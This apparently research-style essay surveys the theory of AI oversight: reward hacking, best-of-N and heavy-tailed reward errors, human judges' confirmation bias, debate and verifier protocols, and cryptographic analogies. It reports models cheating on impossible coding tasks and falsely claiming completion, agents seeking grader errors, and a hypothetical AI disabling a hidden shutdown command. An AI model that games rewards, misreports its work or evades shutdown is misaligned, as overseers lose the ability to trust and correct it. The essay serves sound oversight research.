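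Safe proxies are easier to find when the system can choose only from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues concluded that a useful unhackable proxy always exists in this case, provided that at least two policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition by requiring that the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on one line. The original condition fails with just two policies, because any proxy that neither ties nor reverses them gives the true ranking.

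For an overseer, the main theorem means that any informative but imperfect rating system ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Since practically every rating system therefore has gaps between its ratings and the true goal, learning that a failure exploited one would tell us very little.

The theorem doesn't show how often training will find the overseer's errors. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict and say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts a dishwashing robot's proxy as hackable if the robot could solve climate change instead of washing dishes, an outcome that training would almost never reach.

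*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less demanding definition. It considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the system's behaviour before optimization. Reward hacking occurs if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy, so some proxies can contain errors without leading to reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that its method produces rewards that are not hackable in this sense.

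### Small average errors and large losses

Developers usually test a reward model, a program that predicts human ratings, on responses the system produced before optimization. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that a good result on this test guarantees little. They analyse best-of-N sampling, in which a base model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one it rates highest.

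Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let ε now be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's responses. If the reward model overrates one response in N by Δ and rates the rest correctly, then ε² = Δ²/N, so Δ = √N · ε. A best-of-N sample has about a 63 percent chance of including at least one overrated response.

With ε = 0.01 and N = 100, the overrated response can be 0.1 worse than its score. With N = 10,000, it can be 1 worse, the whole range of the scale, even though the reward model's average error hasn't changed.

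Huang and colleagues prove that, leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss compared with a good alternative policy is at most about

C/N + √N · ε.

The coverage C measures how far the base model's responses are from those of the alternative policy. It is the ratio of the alternative's probability of giving a response to the base model's, averaged over the alternative's responses. As N grows, the first term falls because the sample is more likely to include a good response, and the second rises because the sample is also more likely to include an overrated one. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, both terms are 0.1 at N = 100. At N = 10,000, the first is 0.001 and the second is 1.

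They also prove that no method with the same information can guarantee a loss below the order of √C · ε. A reward model's errors can grow by a factor of √C because a new policy may give overrated responses much more often than the base model did. Whatever the method, a low error on the base model's responses is useful only if there is also a limit on how far the new policy departs from them.

Huang and colleagues designed an algorithm that reaches this limit. It draws responses at random, favouring those with higher ratings, but avoids relying heavily on rare responses. In tests on school-level mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N sampling rose and then fell as N increased, while the reward model's scores stayed high. Their algorithm's accuracy stayed roughly stable at large N.

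*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) is more favourable to best-of-N sampling. It shows that the method is optimal with a well-chosen N if the goal is to win pairwise comparisons, but is still vulnerable to reward hacking. To limit this, the paper proposes approximating a random choice among the top 1/M of responses by rating, so that no response becomes more than about M times as common as under the base model. If the reward model badly overrates one in 10,000 of the base model's responses and M is 100, such responses make up at most about 1 percent of the output.

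### Rare but very large errors

The size of the largest errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a rating equal to true quality plus an error, and a system trained with a penalty on KL divergence from a base model. It finds that the outcome of training depends on whether the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

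Suppose the base model produces an error above t with probability 1/t³ for large t. A new system could behave like the base model 99.9 percent of the time and otherwise give responses with errors above 10,000. Its average rating would rise by at least 10, but its divergence from the base model would be about 0.02 nats. If it instead gave a response with an error above a million once in 100,000 responses, it would get the same gain with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats.

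In both cases, true quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed error, some system can get an arbitrarily high rating this way with arbitrarily small divergence. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Light-tailed errors make this impossible. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 10 requires a divergence of at least 50 nats. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, it increases without limit as developers relax the penalty.

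Errors can average zero at every level of quality, so that the ratings look unbiased, and still not be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. The errors average zero with a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1, and are zero otherwise. Ratings above 6 then go to responses in that range more than a million times as often as to responses whose quality is above 6, so selecting for very high ratings almost always yields a response of ordinary quality.

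Kwa and colleagues examined the ratings of two open-source reward models on tens of thousands of texts to see which case applies in practice. The ratings generally appeared light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. Samples of this size provide little evidence about errors that occur less than once in 100,000 texts, and both reward models are small by current standards. Earlier work had also found that quality falls under heavy optimization even though the ratings appear light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors and quality are not independent.

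A judge who scores on a fixed scale cannot make arbitrarily large errors, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart in its pure form. The losses in best-of-N sampling can still occur, because Huang and colleagues' result already assumes bounded rewards.

### Experiments with human judges

These models describe a judge by a few numbers, such as an error rate. In another comment on Irving's post, Roger Dearnaley argued that human error needs a much more detailed theory. For instance, people make more mistakes when they are tired or rushed, and manipulation can push their mistakes in a predictable direction.

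Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested how well people without specialist training could check an AI system's answers. They gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language.

Participants first estimated the probability of each answer. They then saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always correct, and revised their estimates. After researching the question online for about 20 minutes, they gave a final estimate. Half the participants also received research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

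Participants who received the suggestions chose the correct answer 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone answered 75 percent of the questions correctly, so accepting its answers would have worked at least as well as spending 20 minutes checking them.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports an existing belief. Several participants wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support for it. The research still had some value, since participants' confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

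The poor quality of the suggestions may explain part of the result. For the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39 percent of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

In a smaller preliminary experiment, 192 people answered questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, which was right 75 percent of the time alone. Those who only chatted with it scored 69 percent, significantly worse than the model. Those who also saw its arguments for both answers scored 73 percent, not significantly different from the model's score.

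Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 study by Bowman and others, in which people working with a language model outperformed both unassisted people and the model alone. On the study's factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5) than people who answered incorrectly (5.6). This pattern fits a simple strategy of trusting the model unless you already know the answer.

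That strategy can raise scores without detecting any of the model's subtle errors. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 percent of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, scoring 60 percent on average. A model is right on 70 percent of the questions, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person uses their own answer when they know it and the model's otherwise, the combined score is 20 + 0.8 × 70 = 76 percent. But the person catches mistakes only on questions they can already answer, so the benefit disappears once the model knows everything they know.

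Participants in the main experiment were wrong about 26 percent of the time, which suggests that an error rate of 1 percent may be far too optimistic for difficult questions outside a judge's expertise. At a 26 percent error rate, the chance of at least one error in ten independent judgements is 95 percent. Adding more judges would help less than usual, because people who trust the same answer tend to make the same mistakes.

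The study is limited as evidence about debate because Recchia and colleagues tested simple forms of assistance, not full debates, and expert judges might do better. They note that earlier studies found debate more helpful than advice from a single AI system when that system had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But they knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than judges who saw a leading model's preferred answer.

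Nobody had trained GPT-4 on these participants' verdicts, either. The results therefore show how well people perform on a model's ordinary mistakes, but they don't directly measure how well people would perform after a system has learned what they approve of.

### Systems that aim for approval

The errors of a grader, a person or procedure that evaluates an AI system's plans, are more dangerous if the system has a reason to look for them. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, the researcher Alex Turner objects to building a system whose goal is a high score from a grader.

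Suppose the grader is a very intelligent person who estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. An agent that cares only about this estimate, and not about diamonds, would prefer a useless plan that the grader greatly overrates to a good plan with a slightly lower score. It therefore has a reason to look for the grader's errors, even if training has given it exactly the goal its developers intended.

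Turner would rather train agents to value the diamonds themselves. A child who values hard work plans to work hard because of that value, and has no wish to trick themselves into rating a plan highly. On this view, an agent's values can be imperfect in unusual situations without causing disaster, because the agent uses them to guide its search rather than searching for their mistakes.

Critics reply that this only moves the difficulty, since developers who might build a faulty grader might also instil slightly wrong values and would still need some form of oversight to notice. They also doubt that an agent is safer merely because it considers two or three plans instead of all possible ones, since the process that generated those plans might already favour bad ones. Others think the objection applies mainly to a simple grader that never changes, not to one that improves along with the agent.

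Turner answers that the two approaches differ even when they succeed. An agent that values diamonds will try to make them, while an agent that wants a high score may not, even if its grader cares about diamonds. This is a good reason to distinguish an agent's goal from the feedback that trained it. But it does not show that developers can reliably instil the better goal, and the critics are right that developers would need some way to check whether they had.

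The objection also doesn't rule out using graders during training, because an agent trained on a grader's scores may not have the score as its goal. But even an agent that doesn't aim for a high score can make errors that its overseers miss.

### Errors that survive review

Training on human feedback removes the errors that people notice and leaves the others. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents that do alignment research. The agents it considers are not trying to sabotage the work, but developers use their results to decide whether the next AI system is safe.

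Training an agent against its reviewers can reduce the share of its errors that they catch. Suppose an agent initially makes 100 errors, of which 90 are obvious and 10 are subtle. Reviewers catch 95 percent of the obvious errors and 10 percent of the subtle ones, or 86.5 percent overall. If training eliminates each type at the rate reviewers catch it, 4.5 obvious and 9 subtle errors remain on average. With the same catch rates for each type, reviewers will catch only about 38 percent of the remaining errors.

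The agent now makes far fewer errors than before, and the reviewers have not become worse. But a developer who relied on the original catch rate would expect reviewers to miss fewer than two of the 13.5 remaining errors, when they would actually miss more than eight.

Bowkis and colleagues give several other reasons why people may find errors in AI research harder to detect than errors in human research:

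- AI systems may make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, so reviewers may not think to look for them.
- Some arguments may depend on concepts or patterns that people cannot follow.
- Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have little time for each result.
- Agents that share their training data and internal parameters may make the same mistakes.

Shared mistakes can undermine a conclusion that seems well supported. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in 10 million. If they all rely on an assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, and all are wrong if it is false, the chance is at least one in ten.

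In most fields, experiments eventually expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI alignment cannot depend on this, because developers might discover the mistake only after deploying a dangerous system. They therefore think that agents must perform well, before anyone can check the results in practice, on tasks where human judgement is systematically unreliable.

Their evidence about current systems is less alarming than their prediction. They report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29 percent of samples, but they say many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. They do not measure whether errors become harder to catch as training continues.

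They suggest several ways to find out, using problems with known answers, such as research completed after a model's training cutoff. In one exercise, one team would instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tried to find them with AI assistance. This would measure how often reviewers miss deliberately hidden errors, which could be much more often than they miss ordinary mistakes.

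## When narrowing the risk to one component is informative

Suppose a proof shows that a system can fail only if one component is flawed. People who have to decide whether to rely on the system benefit from this if they can then find, measure or remove the flaw. Five tests help to judge whether they can:

1. People can check the theorem's other premises separately.
2. They can describe the possible defect and look for it without the whole system.
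3. The proof still works when the ideal component makes the errors that people have measured in the real one.
4. The proof allows for the ways an adversary can shape the component or search it for errors.
5. People can repair a defect once they find it.

### Why the tests matter

A failure casts doubt on all of a theorem's premises. Suppose a safety argument has four independent premises, one of which is that the overseer is reliable. Each has a 20 percent chance of being false, and the system fails if any of them is false. After a failure, the chance that the overseer was unreliable is 0.2/(1 − 0.8⁴), or 34 percent. If separate checks had already reduced the other three risks to 1 percent each, that chance would be 89 percent.

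When people can look for a defect by studying the component alone, they can find it before anyone attacks the system. Cryptanalysts could study SHA-1 without breaking into anything that used it, and their results gave users a reason to switch. If the only sign of a defect is that the complete system fails, people learn about it too late to prevent that failure.

An adversary can make a component's measured error rate misleading by searching for errors, as a system trained on a judge's verdicts may do. The adversary can also change the component itself. Suppose developers train a model to imitate human judges, and the training data includes discussions that the AI systems under review helped write. Those systems influence their own judge, and a theorem that assumes the judge is fixed in advance does not cover this case.

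Repair can be slow even when everyone knows what to replace. The Block's *Ethereum researcher Justin Drake calls for 'bunker mode' planning* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Drake recommended moving cryptocurrency to new addresses that hide their public keys behind a hash. He worried that new mathematics might break elliptic curves, which have more structure than hash functions, but he did not say that anyone had broken them. One list contains more than 14 million bitcoin addresses that hold funds and have exposed public keys, and whoever controls each address would have to move its funds.

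The test about measured errors needs new theorems, because a proof that assumes a perfect component doesn't show what happens when the component is slightly imperfect.

### Random oracles with known weaknesses

Nobody can feasibly find a collision (two inputs with the same hash) in a random oracle with long outputs, but cryptanalysts have found collisions in MD5 and SHA-1. *Security of Digital Signature Schemes in Weakened Random Oracle Models* (Numayama, Isshiki and Tanaka, 2008) models such weaknesses by giving the attacker a second oracle that breaks the first in one specific way. Depending on the model, the second oracle returns a collision, a second preimage (another input with the same hash as a given input), or a preimage (an input that produces a given hash value).

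Full domain hash fails against all three. With either of the first two finders, the attacker obtains two messages with the same hash, requests a signature on one and uses that signature for the other. With a preimage finder, the attacker picks any σ, computes f(σ) and uses the finder to get a message with that hash, so σ is a valid signature on that message.

A randomized version signs H(m‖r), where the signer picks a new random string r for each signature and publishes it with σ. This version remains secure against a collision finder. The two colliding inputs it finds contain particular values of r, and if r is 128 bits long, the signer picks the one the attacker needs with probability only 2⁻¹²⁸.

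The randomized version fails against a second-preimage finder, because the attacker can wait until the signer has chosen r. The attacker then uses the finder to get another input, m′‖r′, with the same hash as m‖r, and the old σ together with r′ is a valid signature on m′. The randomized version also fails against a preimage finder, for the same reason full domain hash does.

The signer can block these attacks by signing H(m‖r) ⊕ r instead, where ⊕ means XOR and r is as long as the hash. A different r′ now changes the value that σ has to match. A preimage finder would have to return an input that happens to contain the right r, which is extremely unlikely.

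A collision finder understates the weakness of SHA-1, even though nobody has a practical way to find SHA-1 preimages. SHA-1 processes its input in blocks, and the published collisions leave it in the same internal state after two different messages. If the signer adds r to the end of the message before hashing, the two hashes are still equal for any r. An attacker can therefore request a signature on one message and use it for the other.

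Signing H(r‖m) prevents this attack, because the attacker would have to find the collision before knowing r. But in the model with a collision finder, the order of m and r makes no difference. A proof that still holds when the idealized component is weakened is useful only if that weakness resembles the real component's weakness.

*How Risky Is the Random-Oracle Model?* (Leurent and Nguyen, 2009) compares how much damage a hash function's defects do to different schemes. A collision lets an attacker forge a full domain hash signature, but in one version of the Rabin–Williams scheme it can reveal the secret key. In that version, the secret key is two primes with product N, and a signature is, in simplified form, a square root of the message's hash modulo N. The signer picks one of four roots at random for each message and reuses it whenever the same message is signed again.

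The signer chooses a square root independently for each message, even when two messages have the same hash. Suppose N = 77 and both messages hash to 4. The signer might return 2 for one and 9 for the other, since both are square roots of 4 modulo 77 (9² = 81 = 77 + 4). The difference between the roots is 7, a factor of 77. Two independently chosen roots reveal a factor half the time, and the calculation is just as easy when the prime factors of N are large.

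This scheme has a random-oracle proof with almost no loss, much tighter than the original proof for full domain hash. A tight proof with an ideal hash function therefore does not guarantee that an imperfect one will do only limited damage. The signer can easily fix the scheme by choosing the root according to the hash value instead of the message, so that both messages get the same root.

### Why a single prover cannot be cheap to check

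AI oversight has a similar problem with errors, because the verifier can't practically ask the judge every question and must rely on another party's report of the answers. Debate uses a second AI system to challenge false reports. In a simpler method, the verifier would question a single system, called the prover.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no such method can be efficient for every computation that queries an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* explains that the difficulty comes from computations whose result depends on every oracle answer being right.

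Suppose a computation approves a contract only if the judge approves each of its 10,000 clauses, and the judge would reject exactly one. A dishonest prover behaves as an honest prover would if the judge approved every clause. The verifier can detect this only by asking the judge about the bad clause. If the prover gives no clue about which clause that is, a verifier who asks about 100 clauses has a 1 percent chance of finding it.

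Extra rounds of questioning do not help, because the prover can answer as an honest prover would if the judge were different. The verifier has to ask the judge about nearly every clause, so the prover saves the verifier almost no work.

An honest opponent solves the problem by naming the bad clause, so the verifier needs to ask only one question. The risk is then that the opponent cannot find the clause or has no reason to name it. *How to Avoid Debate* objects that relying on such an opponent may be unrealistic, since debate requires two systems with equal abilities and suitable incentives, at least one of which tells the truth.

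### Computations that tolerate some wrong answers

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi remove the need for an opponent by restricting the computation. They call a computation ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result. A decision that follows a large majority of the answers is robust, but the contract example is not robust in any useful sense, because one answer out of 10,000 decides it.

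To claim a false result for an ε-robust computation, the prover must misreport more than a fraction ε of the answers. A verifier who checks t answers at random misses all the false ones with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. For ε = 10 percent, 44 checks bring that probability below 1 percent, whether the computation uses a thousand answers or a billion. For ε = 1 percent, the verifier needs 459 checks.

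The prover must fix all its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise it could answer the sampled questions truthfully and lie about the rest. Fixing the answers in advance is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. One protocol by Chen, Kalai and Xi uses checksums to hold the prover to its answers, but the verifier's work grows with the size and depth of the computation. Their more efficient protocol relies on cryptography and is secure only against provers with limited computing power.

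*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method, available when the prover is an AI model. The verifier saves the model's state after the model has computed its answers, restores that state before each question, and asks only one question each time. The model cannot adapt its answer to the verifier's other questions because it has no memory of them. This works even against a prover with unlimited computing power, so the risk lies in the isolation of the machine instead of in the cryptography. The method fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset.

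Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with a small image classifier as the oracle. The classifier takes six pixels of a handwritten digit and predicts the digit. Each computation runs the classifier on many random sets of pixels and checks whether more than half of the predictions are a given digit. As the number of sets grew from 256 to about 67 million, the verifier's median number of queries stayed between 74 and 80.

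The experiment shows that the number of questions depends on robustness, not size. It does not show that realistic tasks are robust, because Guan and colleagues selected 50 images for which the smallest computation was already robust. They also point out that for a simple majority, the verifier could have done without a prover by sampling about as many verdicts itself. A prover becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions.

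A robust result can also tolerate some of the judge's errors. Suppose the questions are fixed and changing 10 percent of a perfect judge's answers would not affect the result. If the real judge is wrong on 4 percent of them, the prover has to misreport more than 6 percent to change the result, and the verifier needs 75 checks instead of the 44 needed with a perfect judge. If the judge is wrong on 10 percent, a single false report might change the result, so no small sample is reliable.

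In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people were wrong about 26 percent of the time. Only a very robust computation could tolerate that many errors. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest adding redundancy, for example by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. If five people each have a 26 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority is wrong 11 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, it is still wrong 26 percent of the time.

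Later work extends these methods to computations that keep growing. One added difficulty, according to *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026), is hiding the verifier's samples from the prover.

### Signed answers

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, consider a third way to avoid the limit on single provers, in which the oracle attaches a digital signature to each question and answer. Anyone can check the signature, so the prover can no longer invent or alter a reply. The verifier can then efficiently check any computation, including the contract example, as long as collision-resistant hash functions exist.

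The risk moves to the holder of the signing key, which could be trusted hardware, a laboratory that runs experiments, or a person who signs their own judgements. Chiesa and colleagues say the signer must sign only genuine answers and keep the key private. A prover with a stolen key could fabricate the entire record.

A signature also doesn't make an answer correct. If the judge's answers to the same question vary, a prover can repeat the question until it gets a wrong answer signed, then present only that answer. The signer can prevent this by keeping a record and signing only one answer to each question, but the prover may still look for a different question that the judge gets wrong.

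Signing also helps when the prover's data are confidential. Chiesa and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to prove that a secret molecule passes certain laboratory tests. Without signatures, the verifier can confirm a test result only by submitting the molecule, which reveals it. They also prove that some computations with an oracle cannot be checked privately, even if the verifier can do as much work as the computation itself, and that debate does not remove this limit. If the results are signed, the company can prove that it holds valid signatures without revealing the molecule.

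### The tests applied to five cases

The table applies the five tests to cases from cryptography and alignment. The component in each case is the group, the hash function, the judge or the predictor.

| Case | Can people check the other premises? | Can they look for the defect on its own? | Does the proof survive known errors? | Does it cover shaping and searching? | Can people repair a defect? |
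|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithms on elliptic curves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, but slowly |
| Full domain hash with RSA | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| GKR with Fiat–Shamir | Yes | No | No | No | Only by changing the protocol or its inputs |
| Debate | Not yet | Only where answers are known | Only if the computation tolerates them | Only for fixed questions and wording | Partly |
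| Bayesian oracle | No | Only for common events | Only if the errors have a known limit | Only with an exact predictor | Partly |

Narrowing the risk to an elliptic curve is informative because Shoup's bound on generic attacks needs no unproven assumption, and researchers can study a curve separately from the systems that use it. The bound also changes little when the proof accounts for the best-known difference between a real curve and a generic group, which is that a point and its inverse share an x-coordinate. In Shoup's proof, the attacker learns something about the secret number x when two different expressions are equal, a + bx = a′ + b′x. An attacker who can recognize inverses also learns something when a + bx = −(a′ + b′x). Each equation has at most one solution, so the bound on the attacker's success at most doubles.

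This robustness applies only to discrete logarithms. Brown's proof for ECDSA failed because of the same property of inverses. The verdict on shaping and searching is "partly" because advice bounds cover attackers who use queries to prepare in advance, but not attackers who study the coordinates.

Attackers who study the coordinates are now a more pressing concern. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (October 2026) still reported that nobody knew of an equivalent of index calculus for elliptic curves in general. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic each said that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions with at most three variables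 each.

The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are helping to organize an independent review with Ryan Williams, who had long doubted it. Guan and colleagues also cite a preprint dated 28 October that derives a subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves, assuming the claims are correct.

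The claimed 3-SAT algorithms do not directly break existing encryption, as NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* notes. One reason is that translating a problem into 3-SAT can make it much larger. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives examples of other problems whose natural translations use so many variables that the claimed algorithms would not solve them in subexponential time.

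For a 256-bit curve, a direct translation has to represent about 256 successive doublings of a point, and each resulting point has a 256-bit coordinate. It therefore needs more than 65,000 variables for these coordinates alone. Even at this minimum size, an algorithm for N variables would have to run in fewer than 2^(N/512) steps to beat Pollard's method.

If the preprint is right, Shoup's theorem still holds, and the new algorithm must use information that a generic group does not provide. Designers would need to know whether the algorithm uses a property of some curves, of all curves, or of every group that a computer can work with efficiently. If only some curves are weak, they could replace those curves, but otherwise they would need different cryptography. A subexponential algorithm can be slower than Pollard's method at 256 bits, so the preprint's claim alone does not show whether current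 keys are safe.

Besides the hash function, full domain hash relies mainly on RSA being hard to invert, which researchers can study without looking at signatures. They can also look for collisions in the hash function alone, but other defects involve both the hash function and RSA. For example, if H(m₁) · H(m₂) = H(m₃) modulo N, an attacker can multiply the signatures on m₁ and m₂ to get a valid signature on m₃. Researchers would not find such a relation by examining the hash function without N.

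The scheme fails the test about known errors because one collision is enough for a forgery. The proof also averages over hash functions, while real attackers study one fixed function. However, a random salt chosen later limits what they can prepare in advance. The scheme's main strength is that a designer can repair it by replacing the hash function or putting a random r before the message.

The 2025 attack on GKR shows why being able to check the other premises is not enough. Researchers can verify the interactive protocol's proof separately, but they would find nothing wrong with the hash function on its own. The proof also fails in Arnon and Yogev's model, where circuits can query the oracle. An attacker can adapt the circuit to any replacement hash function.

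Debate does worse on the first test because nobody can yet confirm that training has reached a suitable equilibrium. Developers can measure judges on questions with known answers, but those measurements may not apply to the questions they need debate for.

The debate theorem covers opponents who know everything about the judge, which most random-oracle proofs do not. But it assumes the judge's answers are fixed in advance, so it does not cover a debater whose wording changes those answers. It also does not protect against the judge's mistakes, and the protocol that allows for errors does so only up to an ε-fraction.

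Developers can retrain a judge or rewrite its instructions after finding a mistake, but this is less reliable than replacing a hash function, because the new judge may share the old one's mistakes and the debaters will adapt to the new judge.

The Bayesian oracle fails the first test because nobody can check whether its set of theories includes the truth. Its result does survive limited errors in the calculation. The predictor selects the theory τ̃ with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. Suppose each calculated probability may be up to twice or as little as half the exact value, and the true theory τ* is now the most probable. The calculated product for τ̃ is at least as large as the one for τ*, so

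2P(τ̃) · h(τ̃) ≥ ½P(τ*) · h(τ*).

Since P(τ̃) is no larger than P(τ*), h(τ̃) is at least a quarter of h(τ*). A guardrail could allow for this by multiplying its estimate by four. Such a limit is hard to establish for a large trained predictor, because nobody can compute the exact posterior for comparison.

An exact predictor also withstands an agent that searches for dangerous actions, because the true theory's influence on the estimate doesn't depend on which action the agent proposes. But the agent might find the few actions whose harm a trained predictor badly underestimates. Tests on common events would probably miss these errors, and developers might learn only after an accident that a theory was missing.

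### How much this theory is worth

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and co-founder of the alignment research organization Resolution, defended theoretical work in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He expects AI systems to behave differently once people can no longer supervise them reliably, so experiments on current systems may be misleading. Researchers can study systems close to the frontier or design small experiments that capture an expected problem. They can also write a mathematical model of a superintelligent system and ask which oversight methods would work in it.

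Irving does not expect such models to guarantee safety. He said that nobody can currently prove, even in a simplified setting, that any method in use would keep working as systems become more capable. He said that one model of training he hopes to see "wouldn't give you full confidence". He wants theory to identify obstacles and to show that one algorithm fails where another succeeds. Developers could then test the better algorithm on their own systems.

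Irving also expects AI systems to speed up theoretical work, because a computer can check a proof. But checking a proof does not establish whether its assumptions describe a real judge or training process.

In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that after several years of work he still has no systematic account of what theoretical computer science can contribute, only separate problems where it may help. Results such as IP = PSPACE require a mathematical statement of the claim to be verified. Nobody knows how to write "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" as such a statement, and Aaronson suggests that doing so may be 90 percent of the problem.

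One of his examples is a watermark for text written by a language model. The model uses a secret key when it chooses among likely words, which leaves a statistical signal that anyone with the key can detect. A student can remove the signal by asking for an essay in French and translating it with another program. The mathematics is still correct, but it applies to the particular words the model chose, and the teacher wants to know who produced the ideas.

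Another example is a hidden shutdown command that even the AI system cannot find. Aaronson notes that the system might still disable the command without finding it, by surrounding itself with code that blocks any output resembling a shutdown. A proof that the command is undetectable would not rule this out. He still supports more theoretical work, because he shares the fear that purely experimental methods will stop working when they matter most.

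Sceptics can make a stronger case from the same facts. Experiments have produced most of the progress in machine learning, and Irving says this record makes AI companies reluctant to invest in theory. One of the main obstacles he cites, obfuscated arguments, was discovered in experiments with human debaters. If researchers have to choose the definition of good behaviour, the set of possible attacks and the judge's error rate before they can prove anything, their theorem may leave out the most dangerous failures. A reassuring proof could then do harm by drawing attention away from those failures.

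This is a good argument against treating a theorem about debate as evidence that a deployed system is safe. It is weaker against results that rule out methods. For example, the limit on single provers holds even when the judge always gives the same answer to the same question and the verifier can record every answer perfectly. Real judges are less consistent, but that does not remove the limit for developers who want an efficient method that works for any judge and any computation.

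Researchers can also learn from the result what they would need to add, such as an honest opponent, a robust computation or a trusted signer. They can investigate some of these additions before training a system. To test robustness, for example, they could randomly change a sample of the judge's answers in a proposed computation and see how often the output changes. A computation that often fails under these changes is clearly not robust enough, though the test would not find every dangerous combination of errors.
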